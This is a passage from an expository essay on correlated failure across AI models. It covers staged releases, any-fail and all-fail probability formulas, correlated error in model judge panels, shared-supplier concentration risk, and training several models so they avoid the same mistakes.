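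A trial can also miss rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. After a full release, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

Some faults don't appear until circumstances change. The miscount in Falcon arrived on 28 February 2024 with version 7.11, which went through CrowdStrike's full staged procedure. The company then ran a stress test and sent out four files of the same type without trouble. The fault had been on customers' machines for nearly five months before a file needed the 21st value. A model could similarly pass a staged release and then fail everywhere when a new tax rule comes into force. An attacker who finds a weakness during the trial also has good reason to wait until everyone has the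 model before exploiting it.

Delay is also risky, so CrowdStrike had a reason for its faster route. Suppose attackers are already using a flaw, and a machine without the repair has a 1% chance of a break-in each day. Waiting an hour to see whether the repair is safe exposes that machine to about a 0.04% chance of a break-in, while waiting 30 days exposes it to about a 26% chance. An hour is long enough to reveal that an update crashes computers, but too short to learn much about whether a change to a model's manner has made it sycophantic. Such changes are seldom urgent, so they should have a longer trial than security repairs.

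Keeping older versions helps when a trial fails to reveal a fault. OpenAI could reverse its update in a day because it still had the previous model, whereas retraining would have taken longer and might have introduced new problems. A provider can also let customers decide when to upgrade. If customers are split evenly among the three latest versions, a fault introduced in the newest reaches only a third of them.

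That protection doesn't cover faults that all three versions share. Staying one version behind would not have saved a Falcon customer whose older version also contained the miscount. Successive versions of a model may share many weak points too, particularly if they come from the same pretraining run. And customers who stay behind miss repairs to flaws that attackers may already know about, so a provider may have to withdraw an old version with a serious security problem, even if some customers still want it.

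## When several models are safer than one

A company worried about a faulty update from its provider could keep a second model from another provider. Whether this makes the company safer depends on how many models have to fail before it is harmed.

### One failure or all of them

Suppose a company uses three models, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent. If a single failure is enough to cause the harm, the company escapes only when all three models work. For n models that each fail with probability p, the any-fail formula is:

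P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the three models this gives 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, nearly three times the risk of using one. If harm requires every model to fail, the all-fail formula applies instead:

P(all fail) = pⁿ

The chance of harm is then 0.02³, or 8 in a million.

That tiny number depends heavily on independence. Suppose a fifth of each model's failures come from a cause that stops all three at once, such as a fault in a data centre they share. If β is the shared fraction, the chance becomes roughly:

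P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The shared cause contributes 0.2 × 0.02, or 4 in a thousand, and the separate causes add only about 4 in a million. The risk is 500 times what it would be if the models failed independently. Adding more models to the three would hardly reduce it, because the shared-cause term, βp, doesn't depend on the number of models.

| Harm occurs when | All failures independent | A fifth of failures shared |
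|---|---|---|
| The company's only model fails | 2% | 2% |
| Any of three models fails | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.12% | 0.48% |
| All three fail | 0.0008% | 0.40% |

A shared cause slightly reduces the risk that at least one model fails in a given month, because failures that coincide affect fewer months. Even with the shared cause, a company that needs only one working model is five times safer with three models than with one.

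### Leaks, outages and second opinions

The any-fail formula applies to data leaks. If a law firm sends the same confidential contracts to three providers, a breach at any of them exposes everything. If the firm instead sends a third of its contracts to each provider, the chance of some leak is still 5.9%, but each breach exposes only a third of the contracts. The expected loss is the same as with one provider, and a leak of all the contracts is much less likely.

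Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, makes a similar distinction between desktop computers and websites. An organisation with two desktop operating systems can keep working when something disables one of them. A website built from many programming languages and components has what Rich calls false diversity, because an attacker who breaks into one component can generally expose the whole site. An AI product that passes each customer's file through one model to translate it, another to summarise it and a third to check it has the same weakness.

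The all-fail formula applies to outages if the company can switch providers quickly. A provider that is down 2% of the time is down for about 175 hours a year. Three such providers would all be down together for about four minutes a year if their outages were independent, but for about 35 hours if a fifth of their outages had a shared cause. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same day, and attributes this to shared cloud infrastructure. One newsletter is weak evidence about the cause, but β is meant to account for this kind of event.

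The same system can fit either formula, depending on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses. The designers intended the service to survive as long as one server did. A fire at one site leaves 12 others, and an attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. But if all 13 run software with the same back door, attacking the rest takes little extra work. And if someone can corrupt the whole set by quietly altering one server, the attacker has 13 places to try.

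Cross-checking mostly fits the all-fail formula. Suppose a company puts a yes-or-no question to three models and acts only if they agree. If each model is wrong 2% of the time and all three share a fifth of those errors, they are all wrong about 0.4% of the time. They disagree on about 4.7% of questions, and a person who reviewed only those would catch four-fifths of any one model's errors. But using several models can increase false alarms. If three models check for fraud and the company investigates whenever any of them reports it, the company will miss less fraud but may investigate up to 5.9% of honest customers instead of 2%.

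Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that when every checker makes the same mistake, it looks like genuine agreement. The paper suggests treating unanimity as a possible warning sign, especially on ambiguous or unfamiliar questions. This would be too strong as a general rule, since agreement in the example cuts the error rate to a fifth. The advice makes more sense for unfamiliar questions, where shared causes may account for far more than a fifth of the errors.

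### Schneier's two objections

In 2010, seven years after he signed the report on Microsoft's dominance, Schneier raised two objections to variety as a remedy, one of which was cost. A company that ran half its computers on Windows and half on Linux would need more money and expertise, though not twice as much, because some of the skills overlap. It would also lose the savings of running the same software with the same settings everywhere. He preferred to use one system and guard it well. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) commented at the time that much of the original argument had rested on Microsoft's poor attitude to security, which had since improved. Better security lowers p, the chance that the shared system is compromised.

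The cost objection is very strong where any one failure does the harm, since the company would pay more to be less safe. Where one working model is enough, the company would have to neglect the models badly to lose the benefit of having two. Suppose it can keep the failure rate at 2% by concentrating on one model, but dividing its attention between two raises the rate to 3% for each. If a fifth of each model's failures are shared, both fail at the same time about 0.66% of the time, a third of the single model's failure rate. The pair stops being safer only when each model's failure rate reaches about 8%.

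The provider of a hosted model does much of the work that Schneier's administrators had to do themselves, but a company using several models still has to write and test instructions for each one, and repeat the tests after every update. Cross-checking with three models also means paying for three answers to every question. A standby model costs much less, but it may not work when needed if the company never tests it.

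Schneier also objected that companies can't diversify enough to be much safer. South American farmers had hundreds of potato varieties, but a company can manage perhaps two operating systems or routers from three suppliers. In his view, "two is little better than one".

A single company that wants a fallback, however, is safer with more than one model. If a fifth of failures are shared, a second model reduces the chance of total failure from 2% to 0.43%. A third reduces it only to 0.40%, and a hundred more would make almost no difference. Littlewood and Strigini point out a similar benefit in experiments with separately written programs. The programs' failures were quite strongly correlated, but systems combining several programs were still much more reliable on average than single ones.

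A company may gain little from a third fallback, even though society would gain a lot from a third, tenth or hundredth model in wide use. If everyone is divided equally between two models, a failure in one harms half the population, while with a hundred models it would harm 1%. Society gains only if the models fail on different things. Ireland had many kinds of potato in 1845, but the blight attacked all the common ones. Artificial diversity can easily produce thousands of variants of an ordinary program, but it does little to diversify a model's weights.

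Mixing crop varieties protects even the susceptible plants in a field, because it slows the spread of disease. An ordinary model error doesn't spread from one user to another, so a firm that uses one model gains no such protection when other firms use different ones.

### How many different models can a buyer choose?

In 2026 a buyer can choose from hundreds of models if every separately named file counts as one. Kim and colleagues found 349 on one leaderboard in 2025, but many of those were related. There are far fewer developers to choose from. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank is concerned about financial firms' growing reliance on a small number of AI providers. The bank's research found that firms could be exposed to the same risks even if one used AI for credit scoring and another for managing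 investments.

For cross-checking, it matters more how many different sets of errors are on offer. Researchers have estimated this for panels of "judges", which are models that grade or label other material. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then n judges are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product labels for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The average correlation between them was 0.36, so together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

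Other panels gave similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the mistakes on those items were false reports of a contradiction. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

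On tasks like these, a buyer with hundreds of models to choose from may be able to get the equivalent of only two to four independent opinions. Part of the correlation probably comes from the difficulty of the items, as in the dispute over the baseline, and choosing different suppliers would not remove that part. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, since the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them did alone.

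The effective number also says nothing about outages, since models with very different errors may still share a data centre.

### Shared suppliers behind different products

Insurers care about shared causes of failure because they rely on their customers not all making claims at once. On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report on how AI failures could affect many businesses together. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), which announced the report, warns that such failures could spread across entire industries.

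The report distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, so a single disruption reaches them all. Correlation means that systems with no common provider still fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or ways of reaching decisions. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that a company may buy from several suppliers whose products all run on the same underlying model or cloud service. Correlated systems can keep running while making similar bad decisions, so a company that monitors only for outages would miss the problem.

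Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes how the report sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread:

- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover
- losses with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, where it may be unclear how the system reached its decision or who is liable
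- systemic risks whose causes and scale nobody can reliably determine beforehand

A risk can move from one zone to another as more companies adopt AI or controls improve. The report cites the faulty security update of July 2024 as an example of dependence on shared technology, though that incident did not involve AI.

The report advises companies to trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, limit what AI systems may do, and test whether they can override a system or switch to an alternative. Tracing dependencies is the most useful of these for choosing a fallback. A company that discovers its two products share a base model learns that β is high, even if it can't say how high.

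The report doesn't provide that number. It draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Business Quarter notes that the report did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. This makes it good evidence of what one large insurer worries about, but weaker evidence of how much anyone should worry. The report also suggests watching the insurance market for early signs of trouble, such as rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

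Developers can also share financial backers. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that about 55% of investment in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. In nearly half of the deals between AI firms, measured by value, the investor and the target also had a supply relationship. If a large supplier that is also an investor got into difficulty, several developers might lose funding and computing power together. That could leave a customer's main provider and its fallback in trouble at the same time, though it wouldn't make their models give the same wrong answers.

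### Three grades of diversity

Littlewood and Strigini describe tailored diversity as a third grade, in addition to separation and forced diversity. In this approach, the designer knows where each system is weak and chooses another that is strong there.

Separating models means buying from developers that don't share weights, teacher models or data centres, though the models will still be given the same hard questions.

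Forced diversity could mean training models on different sources or by different methods. A buyer can't usually arrange this, but can pair a model with something that isn't a language model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the second system doesn't have to do the whole job and can be a simple monitor for a complicated main system. For example, if a model reads invoices, a short conventional program can add up the items and compare the result with the total. The program can't read a scan, but it won't share the model's mistakes in arithmetic. Gradient Institute recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside AI judges.

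Engineers might pair two hardware components that are most reliable at different temperatures. To pair models the same way, a company has to know how often each one fails on each kind of work. If half of its documents are scans and half are contracts, for example, and it is choosing among three models, it has to test all three on both kinds of document.

| Model | Failures on scans | Failures on contracts | Failures overall |
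|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| C | 12% | 2% | 7% |

If the models' failures are independent within each kind of document, A and C are a safer pair than A and B, although C is the least accurate of the three. A and C fail together on only 0.15% of documents, while A and B fail together on 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.08, or about 0.37%. Someone who looked only at the overall rates would choose A and B.

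Failures within a category may not be independent, since some scans are worse than others. Littlewood and Strigini give a limit that doesn't assume independence. Two models can't fail together on a category more often than the better one fails on it, so A and C can both fail on at most 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 2%, or 1.5%, of documents. For A and B the limit is 4.5%, hardly better than using A alone.

Researchers developed this method for choosing programs that detect break-ins, and complained that published tests usually gave only average results. A company that picks models by average leaderboard score has the same problem. Its own records of which documents each model got wrong would be more useful.

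### Training models to avoid the same mistakes

Buyers have to choose among models that already exist, but a developer could try to train several models that rarely fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, by Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold, examines whether this is possible with a single set of training data. It measures success by conjunctive error, which occurs when every model in a group is wrong about the same case. Each model must also be accurate, since it would be easy to prevent shared mistakes by training the models to make different ones at random.

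Training each model on separate data works best. If a model trained on a random sample has a 10% chance of being wrong about a certain loan applicant, three models trained on separate samples have a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of all being wrong. But this takes three times as much data.

A developer with a fixed amount of data can split it equally between two models. Each will usually be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data. Under idealised conditions, however, the mathematical guarantee against both failing on the same case is better than the guarantee for two copies of the single model. This advantage grows slowly with the amount of data.

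A developer could also train several models on all of the data, changing only the random seed. This helps if an applicant's bad result came from chance during training, but not if the data were unrepresentative, because every model then learns from the same sample.

Surprisingly, the seeds are most useful when the training method is very stable. Suppose that, with the seed fixed, two different samples lead to the same decision about a given applicant at least 99% of the time. The data then have little influence on the result, so most of the errors must come from the seed, and each new seed gives the applicant a new chance. If q is the chance that one model is wrong about the applicant (below one half) and ρ is now the chance that two samples lead to different decisions, then for k models:

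P(all wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible training sets. With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, three models are all wrong at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of training sets. But such stable methods need a great deal of data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold conclude that collecting more data and splitting it is usually more efficient, unless a developer wants stability for another reason.

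No training method can make up for people who are missing from the data. If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a sample needs about 4,600 people to bring the chance of leaving the group out down to 1%, and about 6,900 to bring it down to 0.1%. If the sample includes no one from the group, training more models on it does very little to protect the group.

These mathematical results apply to yes-or-no decisions with a definite right answer, and the paper leaves text generation to future work. Its main analysis also doesn't cover models that share a pretrained base, although an appendix shows why a shared base can make joint errors more likely. Suppose half of the available base models lead to a 1% chance of error on some case and the other half to a 19% chance. If two models are built on bases chosen independently at random, each has a 10% chance of error on average, so both are wrong 1%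 of the time (0.1²). If they share one randomly chosen base, both are wrong about 1.8% of the time, the average of 0.01² and 0.19².

Pretraining is so expensive that most developers can vary only the fine-tuning. Even a new pretraining run may leave a model open to mostly the same attacks, as it did in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

Individual lenders also have little incentive to use different models from one another. A lender that trained its model on half of the available data would make more mistakes, while most of the benefit would go to rival lenders and to the applicants it wrongly rejected, who would have a better chance elsewhere. A vendor that supplies many lenders is better placed to provide variety because it could train several models and give them to different customers.
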